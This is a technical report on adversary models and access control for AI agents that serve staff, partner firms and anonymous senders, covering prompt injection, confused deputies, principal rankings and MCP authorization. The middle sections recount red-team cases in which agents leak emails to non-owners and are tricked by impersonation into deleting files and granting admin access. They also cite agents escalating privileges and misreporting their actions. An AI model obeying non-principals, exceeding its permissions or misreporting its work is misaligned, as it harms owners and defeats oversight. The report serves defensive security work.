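# Adversary models for AI agents that deal with parties at different levels of trust

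## Adversary models and the parties around an agent

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that calls tools to change things outside the conversation, such as by editing a file, sending an email or paying out a refund. Anyone whose text reaches the model may try to steer how it uses those tools. An adversary model describes who might try, what they can and cannot do, what they know and what they want. It is one part of a threat model, the written account of what an organisation protects, from whom, under which assumptions and by which controls. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *threat modeling* in its glossary as a form of risk assessment that models both attack and defence, for anything from a single piece of data to a whole environment.

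Cryptographers have long proved ciphers secure only against a specified attacker, who may just listen or may also alter messages. Similarly, a firm that has shown its agent is safe against a hostile web page has not yet shown that it is safe against a hostile customer. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes an attacker by position (outside the system, inside it with limited legitimate access, or in the supply chain), knowledge, goal and persistence, and says that most earlier surveys recorded only the goal. Position is the first of these four to change when an organisation opens its agent to new parties.

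A hypothetical equipment-rental firm has a service agent that reads tickets, looks up bookings and issues small refunds. Release 1 serves only staff, who open the tickets themselves, often by pasting in a customer's email. Release 2 gives twelve partner firms API credentials so their software can send requests directly. Release 3 adds a public ticket form and accepts requests from the partners' own agents. The model and tools could stay the same across all three releases.

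### Parties, principals and permissions

A party is any person, organisation or program whose input can reach the agent, whether or not it is allowed to give the agent orders. A principal is a party whose instructions the agent should follow, within limits. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent and sets its tools and permissions, here the rental firm.

Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators and users. These categories depend on role, so a developer who builds an app and then uses it is both operator and user. All other input comes from non-principals, such as the other side in a negotiation, another person's agent, or any document or tool result. Claude should treat any instructions in this input as information, not commands. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave,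 ranks instructions similarly. Fixed root rules come first, then OpenAI's system messages, then the developer who builds on the API (roughly the operator), then the user, then overridable guidelines. Tool output has no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates some to it.

Rankings like these determine whose instruction an agent follows when two conflict, but not whose data each party may access. Both companies put users on a single level by default, and neither ranking stops one partner's clerk from accessing another partner's bookings.

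Ordinary access control does that work in two steps, authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorization, which determines what the caller may do. In release 2 each partner's software is an authenticated API client, a program that proves control of a credential before it sends requests. The firm's server then looks up the credential's entitlement, the full set of customers, data and actions that the credential permits. The current task usually needs only part of that set, called the task scope. For a ticket about one late delivery, the task scope is one booking. The public form in release 3 has no authentication step, so a name typed into it does not establish who sent it.

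A trust boundary lies wherever data or commands pass between parts of a system that the operator trusts to different degrees. The rental agent has one where ticket text enters the model and another where the model's output reaches the refund tool.

### How text becomes a tool call

When an agent issues a refund, the language model generates a message and the surrounding application acts on it. The *Model Spec* describes this process as a loop. A system or developer message lists the available tools and how to call them. To call a tool, the model generates a message with the tool's name in the recipient field. The application runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation as a message with the role "tool", and invokes the model again. This repeats until the model generates a message that ends its turn.

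Suppose a clerk types "deal with this morning's ticket". The model first generates a call that fetches the ticket, then one that looks up the booking, then perhaps one that issues a refund, with an amount and an account. By then, the firm's rules, the clerk's request, the booking record and the customer's email are all in one sequence of tokens, the word fragments the model processes. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces injection attacks to this single natural-language channel. The application labels each message with its role, but the label is only another input to the model's prediction of the next token. OpenAI trains its models to respect the ranking of roles, but the 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* says that production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

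Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or a date, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database never executes a value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no such fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no internal division between data and instructions.

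Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker addresses the model, and indirect when the text is in material the agent reads. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a user asks for a harmless text file, but the injected text leads the agent to open a private login key instead.

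David C advises designers to assume that such text succeeds completely, as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a study of agent frameworks, likewise assumes the model's output is compromised and examines whether the framework executes it. This is a design assumption, not a measured success rate, and defences do lower the rate. Gao and colleagues built a detector that reads attention patterns inside the model. In tests with indirect injection and tampered tool descriptions, it caught 93.4% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. About one attack in fifteen still got past it, and a sender who can file tickets all day can try many times. The worst-case assumption therefore seems right for any tool that moves money.

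### The confused deputy

Injection lets an attacker steer a program, and the much older idea of the confused deputy explains why an attacker would want to. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use that authority for someone who lacks it. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

The events, which Hardy called "nearly true", took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used, and wrote them to a file in its own directory, SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX, including the billing records. A user learned the name of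 the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system let it write to the file, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy finds that the obvious fixes fail. The compiler cannot refuse every file in SYSX, because some users may have legitimate access there, and refusing only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected. He attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its invoker and its licence, with no way to specify which to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the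 debugging output, and the compiler would have used only that capability to write it.

For anyone revising a threat model, the most useful part of the story is that the output routine went wrong without being edited. It was correct when its programmers wrote it, but in Hardy's words "it became wrong when we added home files license". To foresee the fault, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. An agent's tools can go wrong in the same way, and the risk is greater with a language model, which David C considers an "inherently confusable deputy". A booking lookup that was safe in release 1 may be unsafe in release 2 even if its code hasn't changed.

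### The single-user starting model

Gao and colleagues clearly state the model from which much current work begins. The user is trusted, but outside providers of content, such as databases, tools and document stores, are not. The agent is "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it does not set out to violate the user's goals but may mistake planted text for an instruction. The attacker controls everything in the resources they run but cannot act directly on the user or the agent. An attack succeeds when the agent departs from the user's intent. The model does not list the operator as a separate party. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* covers the operator's part by assuming that the adversary "controls content, not code" and cannot alter the framework, the tools or the policy.

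Papers differ on how far to trust the language model itself. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* puts the runtime and tools inside the trust boundary and the model outside it. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, treats the model as an unreliable component that may misunderstand a policy or overgeneralise. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes no assumption about the model's reasoning and relies on a separate monitor that checks every action against a policy. This makes the guarantee more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how well the model resists persuasion. But it depends more on the policy, which the paper assumes faithfully represents "the user's intended behavior".

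All of this suits release 1 reasonably well. Apart from dishonest clerks, the staff want the same outcome as the firm. The hostile text is in pasted emails, and a refund that no clerk requested is clearly an error.

### What each new party breaks

With twelve partner firms, one user's intent no longer defines correct behaviour. Suppose a partner's software requests a rival's bookings, using a valid credential and no injected text. If the agent hands over the bookings, it does what its user asked, so by Gao and colleagues' criterion no attack has taken place. The partners are tenants, customer organisations whose data the firm must keep separate in a shared system, and the revised model has to treat each of them as a possible adversary of the other eleven. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) adopts such a rule for agents that keep memories across sessions. Where several principals share one memory, another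 principal may be the attacker, and that principal's messages carry authority only over itself. Under the same rule, a partner in the booking system is trusted for its own records and treated as an outsider for all others.

The public form removes the trusted request against which the agent's behaviour could be judged. In release 1, the clerk's instruction and the customer's email came from two people, so the firm could at least in principle keep them apart. A ticket from the form is both the task and the suspect text. *Agentao* allows for this by including the user's prompt among its sources of adversarial input. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule bars the agent from issuing any refund on a public ticket, because an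 anonymous stranger has no right to issue one. This is safe, but it defeats part of the purpose of the form, since many of those strangers will be customers with a genuine claim. The firm must either identify them by some other means or leave their refunds to staff.

Authenticating an outside agent does not establish that its requests reflect what its owner wants. If a partner's agent reads a document in which an attacker has planted text, it can present a genuine credential and still send a request that nobody at the partner intended. The single-user model does not account for such a caller. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) does so by treating the identities of running programs as authenticated while assuming that an adversary may fully control the output of any agent's model.

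It is also unclear whether the partner's agent counts as a principal. Anthropic's guidance decides this by the agent's role. An agent that directs subagents acts as their operator or user, and treats their replies only as information. An agent that negotiates for the other side is not a principal. An agent that requests a refund under its owner's credential does not fit neatly into any of these cases. The firm can use the credential to limit what the request obtains, but the credential is not evidence that anyone at the partner wanted the refund.

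## Listing the parties and setting what each may do

An operator can inspect its own system to find the model's inputs, list every party whose text can reach the model, and then decide what each may do. Because the list starts from inputs rather than roles, it can include a partner's agent that fits none of the usual roles.

### From input channels to parties

The inventory begins with every channel that brings text into the model's context. For the rental agent in release 3, the obvious ones are the clerk's chat window, the partners' API and the public form. Others are easy to miss, such as the free-text notes on a booking, the descriptions that tool suppliers write for their tools, and anything the agent saved while working on earlier tickets. The model itself also belongs in the inventory, since its provider trained it and can change or cut off its output.

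For each channel, the reviewer then asks who can write to it, and keeps asking until the answer is a person or "anyone". Whoever enters the text is often not its original source. A clerk pastes a customer's email into the chat, and a partner's warehouse staff type booking notes that sometimes repeat what a driver told them over the phone.

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal agents, shows how far this tracing can go. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of files that OpenClaw loads into the model's context on every turn, including the agent's operating instructions and a profile of its user. The agent can edit all of these files, so anyone who persuades it to add something to them can indirectly write its instructions. One researcher, who had no authority over an agent called Ash, persuaded it to save in its memory file a link to a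 web document that the researcher could still edit. A reviewer who had listed that file as "written by the agent" would have missed the researcher.

Each party then gets a record of its authority, access and accountability. Authority is what the operator has decided the party may do. Access is what the party can actually do through the channels it can write to and the tools behind them. The two need separate fields because attacks exploit access that exceeds authority. For example, an anonymous sender may have authority to report one broken generator, while the lookup tool that handles the report can open every booking in the database. The record should also name the control that prevents the party from exceeding its authority and the employee who approved the decision. If a field is blank, nobody has decided yet, and the tools should refuse the party's requests until someone does.

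### Why one trust score is not enough

A single score for each party, with staff at the top and strangers at the bottom, can't express some sets of permissions. Under such a score, each party may do whatever any party with the same or a lower score may do. Suppose partners A and B should each be able to read their own bookings but not the other's. Whichever partner scores higher can also read the other's bookings, and if they score the same, both can.

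The party list therefore needs four entries for each party instead of a single score. The right to instruct covers the actions a party may set in motion and how much money and computing time they may use. The right to read covers the records the agent may disclose to that party, in any form. Credibility covers the facts on which the operator will take the party's word. Accountability covers what the operator can do if the party lies or causes damage.

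These come apart all the time. A customer whose generator arrived broken is the best witness to the fault but has no right to order a refund. A partner may be fully accountable under its contract and still be an unreliable source on who dented the excavator. For the rental firm, a first version of the list might look like this:

| Party | May instruct the agent to | May read | Credible about | Recourse against it |
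|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Stay within limits set in training; nothing on individual tickets | Text the firm sends to the model, as the contract allows | Its own model versions | Contract; change of supplier |
| Operator (the rental firm) | Do anything within the provider's limits | All bookings, divided by staff role | Its prices and policies | Management; the courts |
| User (a clerk) | Look up bookings; refund up to a set amount | Bookings on assigned tickets | What a customer told them | Named login; employment |
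| Authenticated API client (a partner's software) | Change that partner's bookings | That partner's bookings | What the partner ordered | Contract; revocable credential |
| Anonymous sender | Open a ticket | Nothing until identified | Nothing without a check | None |
| Tool supplier (a courier's tracking service) | Nothing | Consignment numbers | Where a parcel is | Contract |
| Peer agent (run by a partner) | Do no more than that partner may request | No more than that partner may read | Little about what its owner wants | Through the partner |

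The entries in the last column should limit those in the first. If the firm has no recourse against a party, it should not let that party trigger anything the firm cannot reverse or afford to write off. The API client's row also depends on the credential identifying the partner, which the firm needs to establish separately.

Published lists of actors help check that no kind of party is missing. Chu names six classes: developer, operator, user, peer agent, supply-chain actor and environment, which includes tool results and retrieved documents. Chu also gives each class a trust level. Some levels run from "highest" for the developer through "high" and "medium", but the peer agent's is "role-bound" and the supply-chain actor's is "none (assumed)", which are hard to place on the same scale. Chu therefore does not rank the actors in a single order. A malicious operator can authorise the wrong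 tools or decide what is not logged, while a malicious supplier can hide a backdoor in a model or a software package, and these attacks need different controls. Chu concludes that a defence is unsound if it assumes all six are honest.

The six classes are too coarse to use as the rows of the list. Chu's "developer" covers both poisoned training data and the design of the system prompt, which are the work of different companies in the rental firm's case. A partner's software has no class of its own and would probably count as a user, although it may act on behalf of hundreds of people. The anonymous sender falls between user and environment.

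### What the model makers' rankings settle

Chu contrasts these classes with a strict principal hierarchy, typically developer ≻ operator ≻ user ≻ environment, in which the higher-ranked party's instruction wins any conflict. A strict order makes sense because an agent can follow only one of two conflicting instructions. Chu calls the failure to enforce this order "principal trust inversion", in which an agent treats text from its environment as if it came from someone with authority. Chu traces every surveyed attack on the tool layer to this failure, but a single author classified the papers and nobody independently checked the classifications.

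OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a ranking of this kind. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes the new edition as organised around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. The order of authority is still OpenAI, then developers, then users (Infobae, *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores*, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

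Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the revision in which an agent books a business trip with a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. OpenAI wants the agent to stay within both limits, even if exceeding them would serve the user. In another example, a user lets the agent pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but OpenAI still expects it to stop when the decision depends on the supplier's bank details. Because permission to pay depends on more than the amount, a firm that writes "refunds up to $200" in its party list should also specify which account may receive the money.

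Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026, replacing a list of principles from 2023. The constitution, too, places the model's maker above the operator and the operator above the user. *Understanding Principals*, an unofficial copy of the relevant chapter, ties Anthropic's top position to the company's official decision-making processes, so an employee's private wishes would not carry the same authority. An operator can also raise a user to its own level of trust. The rental firm could do that for a supervisor but should be wary of doing it for a partner.

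Anthropic and OpenAI both treat outsiders' text as information rather than orders, but Anthropic ranks parties, while OpenAI gives each instruction and policy a level. An OpenAI user can therefore switch off a default, for example by asking the model to "roast" them, but not a hard safety rule. This matters to a deployer because the application decides which channel each piece of text arrives through. If the rental firm copies a partner's special terms into its developer message, the model gives the partner's words the developer's rank.

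A ranking only settles conflicts between ranks. The deployer must handle everything else, including identifying which of the twelve partners is calling and deciding what happens when two users of equal rank want opposite things. The new Spec does touch on disclosure. In one of Clubic's examples, the model writes to a user's colleagues about changing restaurants and has to leave out the pregnancy the user mentioned in another conversation. There the model is judging what one person would want kept private, but it can't work out which partner owns which booking without the firm's own records.

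Like the 2025 edition, the revised Spec is a goal that current models do not yet fully meet, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A ranking makes good behaviour more likely, but a deployer still needs a control outside the model for every limit that matters.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* shows what can happen when most of these decisions are left to the model. Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents, each running on its own isolated virtual machine. The agents had persistent memory, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. They could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner with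 administrative control, and everyone else was a non-owner. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

Non-owners could often get an agent to comply just by asking. The agents Doug and Mira listed directories, transferred files and ran commands for people their owner had never mentioned, refusing mainly when a request looked openly suspicious. Another agent, Ash, gave in to pressure from a researcher who was not its owner. The researcher contacted Ash about some lost emails, rejected each fix it offered, accused it of a breach of privacy and claimed that time was running out, then asked for a table of all emails since the previous day. Ash returned 124 records with senders, subjects and message IDs, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails. The researcher used no stolen credentials or hidden text. A mail tool that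 returned only the requester's own correspondence would have prevented the disclosure.

The researchers planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details in the mailbox of Jarvis's owner. Jarvis refused a non-owner's direct request for the Social Security number, but when asked for the full email, it handed over everything unredacted. It refused because of how the request was worded, but a right to read has to be tied to the record itself, however the request is phrased. Doug made a similar mistake when it declined to arrange a meeting with its owner but gave away the owner's private email address in the same exchange.

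In the identity case, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner, Chris, and succeeded only after changing channels. The researcher first took Chris's display name and made privileged requests in a channel where Ash had already turned the researcher away. Ash detected that the Discord user ID was still the researcher's and refused. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name. With no history there, Ash accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, but note that this works only on platforms with such an ID.

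Other researchers found ways to cause damage without learning any secrets:

- At a non-owner's urging, Ash wiped its own email setup to protect that person's secret, which remained in the mailbox on the provider's server.
- A non-owner set Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.
- Ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each were enough to put an owner's mail server out of service.
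- After Ash had published researchers' names without consent, one of them used the grievance to extract ever larger concessions, until Ash agreed to leave the server. Its owner reversed this with one message.

Some attempts failed. One agent refused to spread a fake system broadcast containing encoded instructions and ignored made-up administrator tags across more than fourteen variations. Another refused to forge an email's sender address, even as an exercise. Jarvis, which had readily disclosed the bank details, refused to alter the stored emails, although it shared a disk with the mail server.

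Doug and Mira also rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and to have been locked out by an impostor. Shapira and colleagues find this refusal less impressive, because the agents checked the story by messaging the Discord account that the email said was stolen. An impostor using that account would have given the same answer as the real owner, and an owner who really was locked out would have had no way to regain access. The operator can fix this by recording in the party list a second way to confirm the identity of each party with real authority.

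The study shows that these failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate how often. They did not document every unsuccessful attempt, and several people failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The results also don't support a ranking of the two models, because the researchers gave the agents different tasks. One of the eleven main cases, in which Ash circulated a defamatory message for someone posing as its owner, happened after the two weeks ended.

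Shapira and colleagues attribute much of this to the lack of a "stakeholder model", an account of whom an agent serves, who else is affected and what it owes each of them. Without one, their agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most coercively. The researchers suspect that better engineering will not fully solve the problem, because a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data. That may be right for a personal assistant whose owner wants it to use discretion with friends and colleagues, but the rental agent has a narrower job, and most of its stakeholder model can be written as a permissions table that the tools check.

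### How a gap shows up in logs and behaviour

Missing parties are easiest to find if the log records which party prompted each tool call and which channel the request came through. A blank in either field points to a party missing from the list. If the log shows the agent fetching a document at the start of each session and nobody can say who edits it, the document's editors also belong on the list.

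Model providers are easy to overlook because they send no messages. Quinn, which ran on Kimi, broke off its replies with "An unknown error occurred" when researchers asked about the jailing of a Hong Kong publisher or about research on censorship in language models. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to Kimi's provider. An operator who had not listed the provider as a party would probably have looked for a bug in their own code.

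Agents tend to make inconsistent decisions when nobody has set what a party may ask them to do. When a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. The agents compared notes on Discord, and Mira then asked their owner whether it should be more like Doug. The owner had never decided what that researcher could ask for, so each agent had decided for itself. An operator can test for this by sending the same request to several sessions, or through several channels, and comparing the outcomes.

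Leftover processes and files are another sign. Given a simple request to monitor a file, Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition. Doug and Mira each kept a growing file of conversations for a non-owner who had asked them to remember everything. In both cases, nobody had limited how much of the owner's resources a party could consume.

Failing to set what an agent may do also matters when there is no attacker. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) put agents through 2,000 runs with ordinary faults such as missing files and denied permissions. In 64.9% of the runs, the agent did something that the graders rated as a medium or high risk, such as scanning unrelated files or contacting third parties. In one test, a user asked for a summary of a file that the agent had no permission to open, on a machine where it could take administrator rights without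 a password. Nobody had specified whether it could use those rights for the task. GPT-5 escalated its privileges in 14 of 18 runs in the Magentic-One framework and in 1 of 18 in Claw Code. Jha and colleagues introduced the faults deliberately and used a language model to grade most of the behaviour, so 64.9% is not a rate for everyday work.

In half of those 1,297 runs, the agent did not tell the user what it had done. Similarly, Ash reported deleting a secret that its owner could still see in the mailbox. The evidence for a party list therefore has to come from the mail server, the database and the operating system, and the agent's own summary has to be checked like any other claim.

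## What a valid credential proves about a client

A valid credential shows only that the sender of a request has a particular secret, such as an API key. The server compares the key with its records, and the result is the same whoever sent it and for whatever purpose. The sender may still be malicious, several people may share the secret, and the request may contain text that is unsafe for a model to read.

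The credential still lets the firm apply the right partner's entitlement and shut off that partner's account if necessary. But an adversary model that describes the client only as an "authenticated partner" omits at least five situations in which a harmful request arrives with a valid credential.

### Five situations behind one valid key

A hostile customer holds its own key and uses it against the firm. For example, a partner could ask for a quote on every machine for every date until it had rebuilt the firm's price list. The firm agreed to answer each of those requests, and only the pattern is harmful.

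When a key is stolen, the partner is a victim too. One of its developers may have left the key in a public code repository, or an intruder may have copied it from a server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that attackers can take tokens from the client's storage or from the server's caches and logs, and that the resulting requests "appear legitimate to resource servers". A partner's credential can therefore leak from the rental firm's own logs.

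An honest client can also relay hostile text. A partner's software can use a genuine key, work as designed, and still forward a customer's complaint that contains a prompt injection, such as an instruction to send the refund to a different account.

If planted text has hijacked the partner's agent, the request that reaches the rental firm looks ordinary. It contains only a booking number, an amount and an account, so a filter that looks for injected instructions will find none.

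A reseller puts many users behind one credential. Suppose a partner runs an app for 300 small builders and sends all their requests under its own credential. This may be honest, but the firm cannot tell the builders apart and cannot cut off one who abuses the service without cutting off the other 299.

All five can look the same in the firm's log, each appearing as a valid key and a request that somebody later regrets. The partner's records often distinguish them. If the partner has no record of sending the request, someone has probably stolen the key. If it has a record, the firm needs to know what the partner's software had read beforehand and which end user it was serving. The contract should therefore require partners to keep those records and share them after an incident.

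The right response also differs. Replacing a stolen key stops the thief from using it, but replacing the key doesn't help with relayed text, because the next customer's complaint can contain the same line. Suspending the account makes sense for a hostile customer, and for a hijacked agent until the partner has repaired it. Suspending a reseller's account cuts off hundreds of people because of what one of them did.

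### Four kinds of credential

A static API key is a long random string that the firm generates once and the partner's software sends with each request. It keeps out people who have no key, but it prevents none of the five situations. A thief can use the key until someone notices the theft and revokes the key, which may take months.

OAuth is the usual standard for giving a program limited access without giving it a password. It replaces the permanent key with an access token, which an authorization server issues after checking who is asking. The basic form is a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use. Its advantage over a permanent key is that it expires, often within an hour. However, the client needs a longer-lived secret to get the next token, and a thief who takes that secret can keep getting new ones.

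An audience-bound token also names the server it is for, and every other server should reject it. Suppose a partner's software connects to both the rental firm and a courier's tracking service. If one token worked at both, a dishonest courier could use the token it received to read the partner's rental bookings. Audience binding prevents this, but it does not stop a thief from stealing a token meant for the rental firm and using it there.

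A holder-bound token works only with a private key that the client never sends, so someone who copies the token from a log cannot use it. Two internet standards describe this binding. Under RFC 9449, known as DPoP, the client signs a short proof for each request, and under RFC 8705 it presents a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection. An intruder who controls the client's machine may still be able to make its software sign whatever the intruder wants.

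| Credential | What the server checks | If someone steals it | The other four situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | The string belongs to a live account | Works until someone revokes it | Stops none |
| Short-lived bearer token | The token is genuine, current and covers the request | Works until it expires | Stops none |
| Audience-bound token | The same, and the token names this server | Fails at other servers; works at this one until it expires | Stops none |
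| Holder-bound token | The client also has the matching private key | Fails unless the thief can use the private key too | Stops none, though a reseller can no longer simply hand out copies |

The last column hardly changes because the rightful client sends the request in those four situations, and a stronger token only makes the firm surer of that. To limit a hostile customer, the firm needs a narrow entitlement and limits on volume. Against relayed text and hijacked agents, it needs controls on what a request can trigger, such as paying refunds only to the account that paid for the booking.

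The firm can do more about resellers by changing who receives a token rather than the kind of token. If each builder signs in at the firm's own authorization server, the app gets a separate token for each one, and the firm can cut off a single builder. The reseller may object because this reveals its customers to the firm. If the reseller instead sends a customer number with each request, the firm can at least group the requests, but it has to trust the reseller to send the right numbers.

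### One authorized request under MCP

MCP's authorization rules apply most of these ideas to agents. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the official page for the revision of 28 July 2026, makes authorization optional. A server that supports it over HTTP should follow the page's rules. A server that communicates with the client through a local process's input and output should take credentials from its environment instead of following those rules. So when a supplier says that its product "supports MCP", the firm still has to ask whether the product checks callers at all.

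Suppose the rental firm offers its booking system as an MCP server with authorization switched on, and a partner's employee uses an assistant that connects to it. The assistant is the MCP client. Its first successful request takes six steps:

1. The client asks for a booking without a token. The server refuses with the HTTP status code 401 and points to a metadata document. It should also name the scope the request needs, such as permission to read bookings.
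2. From that document the client learns which authorization server issues tokens for the booking system. It fetches that server's own metadata and records its issuer identifier, a web address that serves as the server's name.
3. The client creates a one-time secret and opens the employee's browser at the authorization server. It sends a value derived from the secret and names the booking system in a field called `resource`.
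4. The employee approves. The authorization server returns a code and should add its issuer identifier, which the client compares with the one it recorded.
5. The client exchanges the code and the one-time secret for an access token, naming the booking system again. Someone who had intercepted only the code could not complete this step.
6. The client repeats its request with the token in a header. The booking system must check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for the booking system.

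The client has to send the token with every later request. If the token is valid but its scope is too narrow, the server should answer with 403 and list the scopes the operation needs.

The comparison in step 4 guards against a mix-up attack. Suppose the assistant also uses a tool whose authorization server belongs to an attacker. The attacker tries to confuse the client about which server it is using, so that the client sends the attacker a code from the rental firm's authorization server. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's release-candidate post, such attacks are more common when one client connects to many servers, which is how people use MCP.

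A client must reject a response with the wrong issuer, and also a response with no issuer if the authorization server's metadata lists support for the issuer identifier. The protection is still incomplete because, without that listing, the client proceeds even when the issuer is missing. A later revision is expected to make the identifier compulsory, but the rental firm can have its own authorization server send the identifier now and list support for it in the metadata.

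A client identifies itself to an authorization server with credentials. The Model Context Protocol changelog (2026) requires clients to store these credentials under the issuer's identifier and forbids reusing them with a different authorization server.

#### What the client's own identity shows

The client also needs an ID, and what the ID proves depends on how the client got it. Under the method that MCP now favours, the ID is a web address where the client publishes its name and the addresses to which it may receive codes. This shows control of a web domain, but not that the company behind the domain is honest. According to the official security page, the method also cannot by itself stop another program on the user's computer from impersonating a client that receives its codes on that computer.

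With dynamic registration, a previously unknown client registers itself. This method is deprecated but still works, according to the project's release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). With pre-registration, the two sides set up the client's ID in advance. The previous Model Context Protocol specification recommended this where they already have a relationship. It suits the rental firm's twelve partners because the firm can tie each ID to a signed contract.

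Step 4 depends on a person being there to approve. MCP also allows for clients that act on their own behalf, such as a partner's overnight synchronisation job. The token then identifies a program, and nobody at the partner has approved that particular request.

#### Calling another service

To answer a question about a late delivery, the booking system may need to call the courier's tracking service. Under MCP, it may not forward the token it received from the partner. It must get its own token from the courier's authorization server and call the service as a client.

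Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban. A client that can use its token directly at the courier's service may bypass the booking system's rate limits and monitoring. The courier's logs may show the wrong party as the source of the request. The courier may also assume that the booking system has checked a token when the system only passed it along, and a thief could then take data out through the booking system. The last two are versions of the confused deputy problem.

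A separate upstream token makes clear who is calling the courier, but the booking system now calls with its own authority, so it must itself check whether this partner may see this parcel. If it skips that check, it becomes a confused deputy even though all the tokens are correct.

The same guidance describes an attack on MCP servers that stand between many clients and one outside service. Such a server may use a single fixed ID with the outside service for all its clients. When a user first approves access, the outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser to record the approval. An attacker then registers a new client with the MCP server, gives their own address for receiving codes, and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the approval screen. The attacker receives a code and exchanges it for a token that lets them act as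 the user.

The token in this attack is genuine, and a server that checks only its issuer, audience and expiry would accept it. The MCP server can prevent the attack by asking the user to approve each client separately before it contacts the outside service, on a page that names the client and shows where the authorization code will go.

#### Handles and growing permissions

The July revision removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as a half-finished booking, can issue a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The security guidance forbids servers to treat a handle as authentication. It recommends storing each record under both the handle and the user ID from the verified token, so a stranger who guesses the handle still can't access the record. The same caution applies to any booking number the model supplies.

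Permissions can also build up over time. Under the rules, a client that requests more scope after a 403 error should ask for everything it requested before, plus whatever the new operation needs. This saves the user from approving the same thing repeatedly. But an assistant that reads bookings in the morning and issues a refund at noon may still be able to issue refunds in the evening, when its only task is to summarise a complaint. Anyone who hijacks it then gets all the accumulated permissions, far more than the task needs. The firm can limit this by making the refund scope expire very quickly or by requiring fresh approval for each refund.

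Tabata, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) that the July changes bring no fundamentally new concepts and mainly make existing trust relationships explicit. That seems right, since the previous specification already contained audience binding and the ban on forwarding tokens, and Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* dates the compulsory `resource` field to June 2025. A firm that uses an older version should still review its threat model in light of the July revision.

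Nearly all of these rules protect credentials from theft or from use in the wrong place. MCP's list of supporting standards includes neither DPoP nor the certificate-based scheme, so a thief who copies a token can use it at the intended server until it expires. MCP relies on secure storage and short token lifetimes instead. A hostile partner, a partner's hijacked agent or a reseller can pass all six steps without breaking a rule.

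### Vetting as a second source of trust

A token identifies an account. Vetting means investigating who is behind the account and what they want it for, and it can justify giving one authenticated client more access than another. Model providers now do this for cybersecurity work, where the same request may come from a defender or an attacker.

Checks of this kind used to be coarser. When OpenAI introduced ID checks for organisations in 2025, an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the checks verified the organisation but not its individual users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme started in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work.

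Anthropic offers three tiers of its own. As Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains, each tier relaxes the safeguards on certain Claude models for a different range of security work:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
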